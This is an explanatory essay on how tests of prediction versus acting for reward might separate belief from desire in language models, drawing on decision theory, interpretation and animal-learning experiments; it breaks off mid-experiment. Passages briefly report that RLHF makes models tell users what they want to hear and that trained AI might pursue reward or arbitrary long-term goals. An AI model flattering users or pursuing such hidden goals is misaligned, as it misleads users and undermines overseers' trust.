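# Predicting outcomes and acting for reward as tests of belief and desire in AI systems

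## What is the difference between predicting an outcome and acting for a reward?

People commonly explain what someone does by citing beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are and ought to change when the evidence changes, while a desire represents how things are to be and moves whoever or whatever has it to bring that about. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, and the explanation needs both states. Philosophers and computer scientists now ask whether these concepts apply to artificial intelligence systems, above all to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One way to find out is to check whether a system behaves differently when it predicts an outcome than when it chooses the answer that brings a reward.

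A coin that lands heads 70% of the time can illustrate the difference. Two computer systems each answer "heads" or "tails" before every toss. After the toss, an experimenter shows the first system how the coin landed and corrects it, so that next time it gives a slightly higher probability to the side that came up. The experimenter never corrects the second system, but rewards it for a right answer and gives it nothing for a wrong one. After a few thousand tosses, both systems will mostly answer "heads", and somebody who hears only a handful of answers cannot tell which system is which.

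### Two lists and one basket

Philosophers have a standard example of this difference. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose the man's list includes butter, but he comes out with margarine. The mistake is in his basket. If the detective has written "butter", that mistake is in the detective's list. Thompson (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention*, explains that the detective corrects his mistake by altering his list, while the shopper alters what is in the basket. Even when the two lists contain exactly the same words, they differ in what philosophers now call direction of fit. The detective's list is like a belief, which has to match the world, while the shopper's is like a desire, which the world has to be made to match.

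Spoken sentences have the same ambiguity. "I am going to be late" may be a prediction by someone stuck in traffic or an announcement by someone who intends to keep the host waiting. Anscombe discussed this difference between predicting and expressing an intention at the start of *Intention*, and refused to base an account of intention on our intuitive grasp of the difference.

"Fit" is still a metaphor, and *A State of Besire* (2021) sets out two ways to interpret it. On Michael Smith's reading, belief and desire differ in their tendencies. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when its bearer perceives that it is not so, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist. On the other reading, which Sergio Tenenbaum among others defends, they differ in the standards they must meet. A belief is defective if it does not respond to the evidence, and a desire is defective if it does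 not guide its bearer to the good. Smith's reading is easier to test because tendencies show up in behaviour, so an experimenter can give the system contrary evidence and observe whether the state disappears or persists.

The same paper argues that some states, such as hope, have both directions. A worker whose boss has refused him a raise will probably stop believing that the raise is coming, but he may not stop hoping for it until he sees his next pay cheque. Philosophers call such a state a "besire". If hope works this way, a test for beliefs and desires may find states that behave partly like each, and an experimenter should not treat that result as a failure of the test.

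### The coin, worked through

The usual way to correct a forecaster is to charge it a penalty called log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. A forecaster that gave heads a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 when the coin lands heads (using natural logarithms) and 1.20 when it lands tails. For a forecaster that always states the probability *q* for heads, the average loss on this coin is

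0.7 × (−ln *q*) + 0.3 × (−ln(1 − *q*)).

This average loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where 0.7/*q* equals 0.3/(1 − *q*), and its value there is 0.61. It rises to 0.69 for a forecaster that gives heads a probability of 0.5 and to 0.76 for one that gives 0.9. A forecaster that gives heads a probability of 1 has an infinite loss the first time the coin lands tails. Correction by log loss therefore moves the first system's forecast towards the coin's real frequency and keeps it there. If the system has to answer with a word instead of a number, and picks the word at random according to its probabilities, it will answer "heads" on 70% of tosses.

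Suppose the experimenter pays the second system 1 for each correct answer, and the system answers "heads" on a share *r* of the tosses. Because the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the system is correct on a share 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*), or 0.3 + 0.4*r*, of the tosses. Answering "heads" 70% of the time makes it right on 0.58 of the tosses, while answering "heads" every time makes it right on 0.70, the highest share possible. The best policy (the rule, possibly a random one, by which a system picks its answers) is therefore to always say "heads".

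The frequency of the answers alone is not a reliable test of whether a system is predicting or acting for reward. Here the predictor says "heads" 70% of the time and the rewarded system says it every time. But a predictor set up to name the likelier side also says "heads" every time, and a rewarded system that still chooses with some randomness may say it 70% of the time.

Changing the payments distinguishes the two systems much better. If a correct "heads" still earns 1 but a correct "tails" earns 5, the expected payment is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for answering "heads" and 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for answering "tails". The system that maximises its payment switches to "tails", even though heads is still more likely. It is now wrong on 70% of tosses but earns more than twice what it would earn by answering "heads". Switching raises its expected payment whenever a correct "tails" earns more than 7/3 of what a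 correct "heads" does. Log loss has no term for payments, so the predictor's best forecast for heads stays at 0.7.

The experimenter can also change the coin and leave the payments alone.

| Chance of heads | Payment for correct heads / tails | Best forecast of heads under log loss | Expected payment for "heads" / "tails" | Best-paid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 / 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 0.3 | heads |
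| 70% | 1 / 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 / 1.5 | tails |
| 90% | 1 / 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.5 | heads |

Only the payments differ between the top two rows, and only the paid system's answer changes. Psychologists call this a dissociation, meaning that a change affects one thing and leaves another as it was. This dissociation is central to the tests because beliefs and desires should respond differently to a change in payment. The payment for a correct "tails" is no evidence about how the coin will land, so it should affect a state that drives the system towards payment but not one that tracks the coin.

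The coin changes between the lower two rows, and both systems' answers change with it. The paid system's answer has to change because its best answer depends on the chances as well as the money. A system that gets this right across many coins and payment schemes behaves as if it had something like a belief and something like a desire and combined them. Decision theorists have worked out how to infer both from a long enough series of bets.

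A single answer under one set of conditions can't show what a system believes or wants, or whether it has beliefs or desires at all. The answer "heads" fits a system that believes heads is 70% likely and gets the same payment for either correct answer. It also fits a system that believes heads is only 10% likely but earns 10 for a correct "heads" and 1 for a correct "tails", because 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1. And it fits a program that always prints "heads". A thousand more answers under the same conditions would not rule out any of these explanations.

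Two cautions apply even to the switch. First, announcing that "tails" now earns 5 changes what the system has reason to believe about how to get the reward. Its desire for the reward, if it has one, is what the test is meant to detect, and that is supposed to stay constant throughout. Second, the speed of the switch matters. If a system needs thousands of tosses under the new scheme before it changes its answer, it may only have replaced one habit with another. The change is harder to explain that way if the system reads the new rewards and switches on the very next toss.

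### Published versions of the contrast

Several works on language models come close to the coin test. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) defines belief and desire with the same structure. A belief is a part of a system's state that has high mutual information with its past observations, so knowing one tells you a lot about the other. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with the system's actions. In the coin example, a running estimate of how often heads comes up would be a belief, and a pull towards payment that stays the same however the coin lands would be a desire. The definition fits less well for desires that a system gains or loses through experience.

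*Express Your Doubts* (2025) comes closest to stating the contrast. It warns against reading a model's output probabilities as its estimates of how likely things are in the world. On its account, a model in effect selects a way of continuing the text, and the distribution it selects from is its "desire". Training on human feedback, training on example instructions or putting sample answers in the prompt can shift that distribution. The output can then depart from the real frequencies "even with unbiased beliefs", as when a system rewarded for saying "tails" says it about a coin that favours heads.

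Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out something like the changed-payment experiment. They kept a case fixed, such as a patient who may have kidney disease, and varied the instructions about when to act, giving the model a probability threshold, a statement of how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm, or a bet. They matched the versions so that an ideal decision-maker would treat them alike. For example, a threshold of 33% corresponds to a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, and to a bet at 2:1 odds. (By the same arithmetic, payments of 1 and 5 on the coin amount to the instruction "say tails if its chance is above one in six".) For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief per case predicted the answers well across these versions. This is decent evidence for something belief-like. It is weaker evidence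 of desire, because the payoffs came from the instructions, and a model can follow instructions about payoffs without caring about the payoffs.

Passing such a test may not be enough to show that a system has beliefs and desires. A program of a few lines would fill in the last column of the table without error by multiplying each chance by its payment and picking the larger product. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes how Daniel Dennett and others respond to a similar worry about thermometers. They hold that we should attribute beliefs and desires to a system only where doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. The program probably fails that standard, since anyone can see what it does by reading the code. The answer is much less obvious for a language model. It depends partly on what the model's behaviour shows and partly on what researchers can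 find inside it, and even with both kinds of evidence, philosophers may disagree about whether to call the result belief.

### How a language model gets both kinds of training

A language model starts out much like the coin predictor. Its developers train it on a huge amount of existing text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable in that context. A model with only this training is called a base model. It predicts text, and it predicts the world only through text. If its training data recorded the coin's tosses faithfully, a good base model would give "heads" a probability near 0.7 after the words "the coin landed". If people had recorded only the surprising tosses,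 the model would give "heads" a lower probability, and that would still be a correct forecast of the text.

Reinforcement fine-tuning comes afterwards and resembles the paid system's situation. The model now writes its own answers, and each one earns a numerical reward. The reward may come from human raters, a second model that has learned to imitate them, or an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether the model's code runs. Training then gradually makes highly rewarded answers more likely. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes the version with human raters, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model produces several answers to the same prompt and users rate them. It concludes that such methods make models better at telling users "what they want to hear". Nobody has to show the model the right answer. If the raters gave five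 times as much reward for a correct "tails", training would push the model towards "tails", whatever the exact formula.

### Why the question arises for models that have had both

The chatbots people use are first trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned for reward. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that after fine-tuning, a model's internal states also serve to obtain the fine-tuning reward, and that truthfulness is part of what raters reward. This weakens the argument that language models lack beliefs because their internal states serve only to get next-token probabilities right and so cannot aim at truth about anything else. According to the paper, that argument describes base models at best.

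The effect of training for reward can be easy to see in a model's outputs. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a dirty joke whose most likely last word is a swear word. A chatbot may well be able to predict that word, but it will often end the joke differently because its training penalised swearing. The website calls this "steering", as opposed to pure prediction. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo after RLHF with their base models, and found the RLHF versions consistently worse at predicting text. This held even for chat conversations, the kind of text such models are supposed to produce, and further training on the target texts did not close the gap. These models are now old, and worse prediction does not amount to desire, since a damaged predictor also predicts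 worse. The result does show that one cannot take a fine-tuned model's output probabilities as its forecasts without further argument.

One could still describe a fine-tuned model as only a predictor, which has come to "expect" that the assistant in the conversation never swears and writes accordingly. Some long-standing "predictive processing" accounts of the brain make a similar proposal. They hold that a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry, and that a desire is just a prediction that persists against the evidence until action makes it true. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire at once. A person reaching for a mug has to register both where her hand is now and where it is to go, and the more firmly a single prediction resists the evidence, the less it can reflect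 that evidence. The objection also applies to the coin example. A system that answers "tails" for the money but still says 0.7 when asked for the chance of heads cannot be relying on a single fixed prediction of tails. It might, though, be relying on several predictions, one about the coin and another about what an assistant would say, and behaviour alone may not rule that out.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model trained on reward must want reward. In the coin example, the payment may be what shaped the system or what the system is after. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that rival accounts of what drives a trained AI, including the pursuit of reward for its own sake and an almost arbitrary long-term goal, all predict behaviour that reinforcement learning would favour. A comment on the post *Models Don't Get Reward* goes further, suggesting that such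 a system may not be trying to maximise anything.

The difference matters in practice because the same thought can be harmless as a belief and dangerous as a desire. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts an AI system that believes an earthquake or a war has happened with one that has such an event as its goal. Likewise, a system may believe that banks often deny loans to a certain group, or it may have that as a goal. Much research on the insides of language models looks for concepts, but Chalmers argues that finding them is not enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system may be representing that humans are to be killed or that they are not. Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't show whether the system believes it, wants it or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Finding the concept of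 war in a model that is drafting a news summary therefore doesn't by itself give an engineer reason for either alarm or reassurance.

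## Can choices and bets reveal beliefs and desires separately?

Anyone who accepts a bet acts on both a belief and a desire, so one bet reveals only their combined effect. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed separating them by offering someone a series of bets. He assumed that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much a person wants it. The expected utility of a bet is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

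### Ramsey's method

Suppose an experimenter wants to measure how strongly a woman called Clara believes that a coin will land heads. The experimenter starts by looking for some other proposition that Clara has no stake in and considers exactly as likely as not. Ramsey called a proposition "ethically neutral" if its truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the person wants anything. Whether a stranger's phone number ends in an even digit is probably ethically neutral for Clara. The experimenter lets her choose between winning £100 if the digit is even and winning £100 if it is odd, with nothing otherwise. If she has no preference, her degree of belief *b* that the digit is even must satisfy

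*b* × *u*(£100) + (1 − *b*) × *u*(£0) = *b* × *u*(£0) + (1 − *b*) × *u*(£100),

where *u* stands for utility. Clara prefers £100 to nothing, so the two sides are equal only if *b* is 1/2. This derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* set out, depends on neutrality. If Clara were hoping for an even digit, £100 with an even digit would have a different utility from £100 with an odd one, and the equation would no longer give 1/2.

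The experimenter can now use the phone number to measure utilities. Utility has no natural zero or unit, any more than temperature in Celsius does, so the experimenter sets *u*(£0) at 0 and *u*(£100) at 1. If Clara would exchange the bet on an even digit for £25 in cash, but for no less, then £25 has a utility of 1/2. A bet that pays £100 for an even digit and £25 for an odd one has an expected utility of 3/4, so whatever sum she would exchange for that bet has a utility of 3/4. By continuing to halve the gaps, the experimenter can find the utility of any sum as precisely as necessary. Suppose that £49 turns out to have a utility of 0.7 for Clara. (All these figures fit a utility that grows with the square root of the money.)

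Only then does the experimenter turn to the coin. Clara would exchange a bet paying £100 on heads and nothing on tails for £49. The bet's expected utility is her degree of belief in heads times 1, which must equal the 0.7 that £49 is worth to her, so she believes in heads to degree 0.7. In general, if someone finds a sure outcome A exactly as good as getting B if a proposition is true and C if it is false, her degree of belief in the proposition is

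(*u*(A) − *u*(C)) / (*u*(B) − *u*(C)).

An experimenter who ignored the utilities and divided £49 by £100 would have concluded that Clara thinks heads is slightly less likely than tails.

### What Savage's theorem adds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to get probabilities and utilities from preferences alone, without finding an ethically neutral proposition first. He described an act as a list of the consequences that it would have in each possible state of the world. If someone's preferences among all such acts satisfy his postulates, there is one probability function *P*, and one utility function *u* apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that the person prefers act *f* to act *g* exactly when

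Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) > Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*g*(*s*)),

where the sums run over the states *s*. (Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, so these are strictly integrals.)

Some of the postulates concern consistency. The person must be able to rank any two acts, and her rankings must not be circular. States in which two acts have the same consequence must not affect which act she prefers. She must also prefer at least one consequence to another, and be able to divide the states finely enough for bets to measure small differences in probability.

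*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) examines the two further postulates Savage needs to infer beliefs from bets. The third postulate requires that someone who prefers one consequence to another still prefers it whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that make no difference to any of her choices. The fourth requires that the size of the prize does not affect which event she would rather bet on. If she would rather bet on heads than on rain tomorrow when the prize is £100, she must have the same preference when the prize is £9. An observer can then take her preference for betting on heads as a sign that she considers heads more likely than rain.

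### Paying for honest probabilities

A quicker method is to ask for a probability and pay according to its accuracy. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the revealed outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A forecast of 0.7 for heads scores 0.09 if the coin lands heads and 0.49 if it lands tails, and lower is better. Someone who believes in heads to degree *p* but states *q* expects a score of

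*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Only the last term depends on what she states, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If she believes the probability is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating one's real probability gives the best expected score. Log loss, which was used to train the coin predictor, is also proper. Scoring by the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it is not proper, because stating 0.7 then gives an expected score of 0.42 and stating 1 gives only 0.30, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating.

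Under a proper scoring rule, an actor can give the same answers as a predictor. If a system cares only about its payment and believes heads is 70% likely, it will state 0.7, and so will a system that training has only corrected towards the coin's frequency. Changing the payments doesn't always reveal the difference. Both systems will still state 0.7 if the experimenter switches from the Brier score to log loss, which is also proper. But if the penalty becomes the absolute gap between the stated probability and the outcome, the system that cares about payment should move to 1, while the predictor stays at 0.7.

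Proper scoring rules produce honest answers only if the forecaster values the score itself or values money in strict proportion to its amount. If an experimenter paid Clara £100 multiplied by one minus her Brier score, she would do best to hedge by stating about 0.65 instead of 0.7, because each extra pound matters less to her as the payment grows. The forecaster must also be unable to influence the outcome. Baccelli describes an archer who will receive £100 if he misses a target. He may bet on a miss because he intends to miss, whatever he believes about his aim.

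### Different beliefs, identical bets

A more serious obstacle is that people may value the same prize differently depending on what happens, which decision theorists call state-dependent utility. Suppose Ann believes that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads and values an extra pound equally either way. Ben believes the chance is 0.5, but he has promised to buy his friends dinner if the coin lands heads. He would need money more then, so he values an extra pound 7/3 times as much after heads as after tails.

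Consider any bet that pays *x* pounds on heads and *y* pounds on tails. It is worth 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* to Ann. To Ben it is worth

0.5 × (7/3)*x* + 0.5*y* = (5/3) × (0.7*x* + 0.3*y*).

Ben's figure is always 5/3 of Ann's, so they rank every bet in the same order. No change in the payments can make them choose differently. For example, switching to 1 for a correct "heads" and 5 for a correct "tails" makes both of them say "tails". Many other people would also bet the same way, such as someone who believes heads is 90% likely but values a pound 7/27 as much after heads as after tails. The bets depend only on each probability multiplied by the value of a pound in that case, and many pairs of numbers have the same product.

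The Brier score doesn't help either. A penalty that Ben pays after heads costs him 7/3 as much as the same penalty after tails, so he chooses *q* to minimise

0.5 × (7/3)(1 − *q*)² + 0.5*q*² = (5/3) × (0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²).

The expression in the last brackets is Ann's expected penalty, which is lowest at 0.7, so Ben states 0.7 for a coin he believes is fair.

Engineers can produce the same effect in a system that nobody pays. When one kind of example is rare, or mistakes about it are costly, they often multiply the training loss on that kind by a number called a class weight. If they train a predictor on a fair coin with log loss and give heads a weight of 7/3, its average loss is

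0.5 × (7/3) × (−ln *q*) + 0.5 × (−ln(1 − *q*)),

which is also lowest at *q* = 0.7. They could get the same forecast by leaving the loss alone and showing the predictor seven heads for every three tails. It would be natural to describe the first predictor as caring more about errors on heads, and the other as having learned from slanted data, even though their forecasts are identical.

Baccelli uses a case that Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage to work through several forms of the problem. Mrs Smith needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants to know what her husband, a surgeon, thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to infer his opinion from his bets. Mr Smith values £*x* at *x* if she lives. How much he values it if she dies depends on how he would react to her death.

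| Mr Smith's reaction if she dies | Value of £*x* to him then | His real belief in success | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
| Renounces worldly goods | −*x* | 2/3 | Failure is less likely than an impossible event |
| Stops caring about anything | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | Success is certain |
| Enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | 1/2 | Success has a probability of 2/3 |

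The cautious Mr Smith violates Savage's fourth postulate. With £100 to win, he would rather bet on a one-in-ten event that requires the operation to succeed, for an expected utility of 10, than on the operation failing, for an expected utility of 5. With £9 to win, he would rather bet on failure, because that bet has an expected utility of 1.5 and the other has 0.9. The Mr Smith who renounces worldly goods violates the third postulate. In both cases, the violation shows the decision theorist that something is wrong. The Mr Smiths in the last two rows satisfy every postulate, so Savage's method gives a precise but false answer. According to Baccelli, even when a person's preferences satisfy all the postulates, we can safely conclude only one thing about his beliefs, that he gives a probability above zero to any event that makes a difference to his choices.

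Savage thought that the consequences in such cases are described too coarsely. He counted "£50 and she has died" and "£50 and she has lived" as different consequences, which a person may value differently. Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem would then require preferences about impossible acts, such as one that leads to "£50 and she has lived" even if the operation kills her. He thinks that Ramsey's approach, depending on how one describes the outcomes, either can't express cases like Mr Smith's or has the same difficulty with them.

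### When the chooser may be irrational

Ann and Ben both choose rationally. If an observer can't assume even that, many more interpretations fit what someone does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem for algorithms that try to learn what people want by watching them. They modeled a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assumed that the observer already knows the entire policy, so more data would not help.

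Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy. For example, the system that gets paid for its guesses about the coin may want money and be good at getting it. It may want to lose money and be so bad at losing it that it always picks the answer that pays best. Or it may want nothing and simply follow a rule. Changing the payments doesn't rule out any of these interpretations, because a complete policy already includes the system's answers under every payment scheme.

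Preferring simpler interpretations doesn't rule out empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Any correct pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, paired with a reward function that is zero everywhere. A few more can produce a planner that picks the most rewarding action, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Both of these empty interpretations are therefore always among the simplest.

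Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't settle whether an agent wants something or its opposite. For any planner and reward function that fit the agent's policy, reversing the sign of both gives a pair that fits equally well and takes hardly any more code to write down. An assistant that inferred the reversed pair would predict a person's actions perfectly but work against everything that person wanted.

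The interpretation that people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than the empty ones. It has to specify how biased the person is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Their results about simplicity also depend on measuring program length in a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem.

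An observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Economists often assume that people choose what is best for them, which rules out the reversed interpretation but treats every mistake as a preference. On that assumption, someone who keeps failing to stop smoking simply wants to smoke. A weaker assumption is that people make random errors but choose better options more often. Human errors, however, are often systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions an observer needs "normative", and argue that people must share many of them because they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. People can reasonably reject a planner that ignores all rewards, but they do so based on what they already think minds are like, since the policy alone doesn't rule it out.

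They also suggest looking at how the person or system reaches its decisions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but one algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. An observer could read the algorithm to find out which she wants, provided they know what its internal variables stand for.

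### Changing the evidence as well as the payments

An experimenter can try to tell Ann and Ben apart by giving them new evidence about the coin, but some evidence won't separate them. Suppose a witness glimpses the coin and reports heads, and both think this report is three times as likely if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. Ann's odds on heads go from 7:3 to 7:1. Ben's go from 1:1 to 3:1, and multiplying by the extra value he places on money after heads gives 7:1 again. Both now state 0.875 under the Brier score, and their bets still match. This happens because Ben's extra concern for heads has the same effect as a different starting belief, and evidence of this kind multiplies both people's odds by the same factor.

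A long run of tosses can distinguish Ann from Ben. If the experimenter shows them several thousand tosses of a fair coin, Ann should come to believe that heads is 50% likely and state 0.5. Ben already believed that, and will keep stating 0.7 as long as heads means paying for dinner. The experimenter can then infer both Ben's belief and the extra value he places on heads, provided his beliefs follow the frequencies. Someone who still expected 70% heads after the tosses would also keep stating 0.7.

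The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler developed a related method, which asks people to choose between gambles with stated chances. Suppose the experimenter tells Ann and Ben to assume that heads has a chance of 0.3, then asks whether they would prefer an extra pound if the coin lands heads or if it lands tails. Ann would choose the pound on tails, which is worth 0.7 to her, against 0.3 for heads. Ben would be indifferent, since 0.3 × 7/3 is also 0.7. His indifference shows the experimenter that he values an extra pound 7/3 times as much after heads as after tails. The experimenter can then divide that factor out of his ordinary bets to find his real belief, which is 0.5.

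Baccelli favours this approach but thinks that it goes beyond what choices can show. Karni and Schmeidler's theorem also requires people to say whether they would prefer one gamble with one set of beliefs or another gamble with different beliefs, a choice that no one ever faces. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares a version of the method that starts from an arbitrary auxiliary probability with one based on Karni and Schmeidler's earlier axioms, and finds that only the second guarantees a unique answer. Karni (1999) proposed an experimental design for the same purpose in *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent*.

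### Charity

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in interpreting speakers of an unknown language. Donald Davidson, developing an idea of W. V. Quine's, argued that an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is largely rational and has largely true beliefs, an assumption called the principle of charity. *A New Approach to Charity* explains that Davidson's basic evidence consisted of facts about which sentences the speaker accepts as true.

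David Lewis extended charity to desires. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the answers, not proposing a practical method for finding them. One of his principles requires an interpretation to make Karl's behaviour rational, and another requires it to give him the beliefs and desires that people would have had in his place. The rationality requirement alone would rule out little, because any behaviour is rational for a person whose only desire is to do exactly what he does. Charity about the content of desires rules out that interpretation, along with the one on which the system wants to lose money but keeps winning it by mistake.

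An interpreter who has heard about the dinner can use the principle of charity to tell what Ben believes and wants. An interpreter who hasn't must decide whether Ben wrongly thinks that a fair coin favours heads, or knows that it is fair and cares more about money after heads for no apparent reason. Charity counts against both explanations, since the first gives Ben a false belief and the second a peculiar desire, and the principle does not specify how to weigh error in belief against strangeness in desire.

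It is also unclear whose beliefs and desires an interpreter should use as a guide to a language model's. A person can imagine being in Karl's place, but training may have given a model desires that no human has. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admitted that he had stated his original problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind. Interpreters who accept this point would have to decide whether a language model's kind includes people, other models or only copies of the same model.

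### Settling for prediction

Some decision theorists give up on separating beliefs from desires. They assign a single value to each prize in each state and leave open how much of that value comes from probability. For Ben, a pound would have a value of 7/6 after heads and 1/2 after tails. Baccelli accepts that such values are enough to predict much economic behaviour, but he rejects the approach because people often want to know someone's beliefs for their own sake. Mrs Smith wants her husband's medical opinion, and predicting his bets would not tell her whether to have the operation. Likewise, anyone who uses a system's forecasts to make decisions needs to know whether 0.7 is its estimate of the probability of heads or the result of its caring more about heads.

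Ramsey moved away from treating his method as a measurement of something in the mind. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he reinterpreted his probabilities as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that Savage's probabilities and utilities may not match a person's actual beliefs and desires, but suggest that a match is still the best explanation of why the representation works. That argument is strongest when the same probabilities and utilities keep predicting choices in new situations. Ann and Ben's bets match exactly at first, but after several thousand tosses of a fair coin, an observer who had treated them as the same kind of bettor would wrongly predict the bets of one of them.

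## How can a test tell a response to an expected outcome from an action taken to bring it about?

Psychologists can't explain a bet to an animal, so they look for beliefs and desires by changing what the animal's behaviour achieves. They distinguish two kinds of learned behaviour. An animal makes a Pavlovian response because it has learned that a signal comes before something important, such as food, and it responds whether or not responding helps. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal for food, although this did nothing to bring it. An instrumental action depends on its effect, as when a rat presses a lever because pressing has produced food. Both can look like an attempt to get something. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the effect of the behaviour and see whether the animal changes what it does.

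### Pecks that cancel the food

In 1968, the psychologists Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins briefly lit a key, a disc on the wall of a pigeon's box, and then delivered grain. The pigeons did not have to do anything to get the grain. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials, and most first pecked it between the 20th and 40th trials. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light did not signal food, did not reliably peck.

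The pigeons' pecking at the lit key looks like a Pavlovian response, but they may have come to believe that it produced the grain, since grain did follow their pecks. Williams and Williams tested this in 1969 by making a peck turn off the light and cancel the grain for that trial, which psychologists call an omission procedure. A pigeon that pecked in order to get food should stop, because it could then eat on every trial. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the pigeons pecked less than before but did not stop, and lost a lot of food as a result. When the experimenters added another lit key that had no effect on the food, pigeons that could not stop pecking were able to peck that key instead.

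In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared two kinds of trial in the same pigeons. A peck at a red key cancelled the food, whereas food followed a white key about equally often whatever the bird did. They concluded that pigeons are sensitive to the cancellation even though it does not stop them from pecking. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, Schwartz and Williams (1972) sorted pecks by duration. Rewarding some pecks and not others changed how often the birds made long pecks, but not how often they made short ones. They suggested that the short pecks come from the pigeon's normal way of feeding. If so, an experimenter who counts all pecks together is measuring a mixture of Pavlovian responses and instrumental actions.

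A later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, with a slightly different procedure, found much less of this self-defeating pecking. Lesaint and colleagues think the pigeons themselves may have differed, and they simulated the difference with two learning systems. One system learns what each action leads to and gives higher scores to actions with better results. The other attaches value to things, such as the light, and gives higher scores to actions directed at valuable things, regardless of the results. The simulated pigeon adds the two systems' scores after weighting each one.

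Suppose that pecking is 1 unit worse than waiting according to the system that considers results, and that the light has acquired a value of 0.8. Waiting scores 0. If the light's value has a weight of 0.3, pecking scores 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.46, so the pigeon will usually wait. If the weight is 0.6, pecking scores 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the pigeon will peck slightly more often than it waits, even though it has learned the same facts about the light and the food. Lesaint and colleagues set their weights by hand and reproduced only the general pattern of the results, so the simulation shows that such a mixture could explain both experiments, but not that it does.

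### Food that retreats

Walking up to food seems much more purposeful than pecking at a light. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested whether chicks walk towards food because doing so gets them closer to it. He put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup they had learned to eat from. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick moved.

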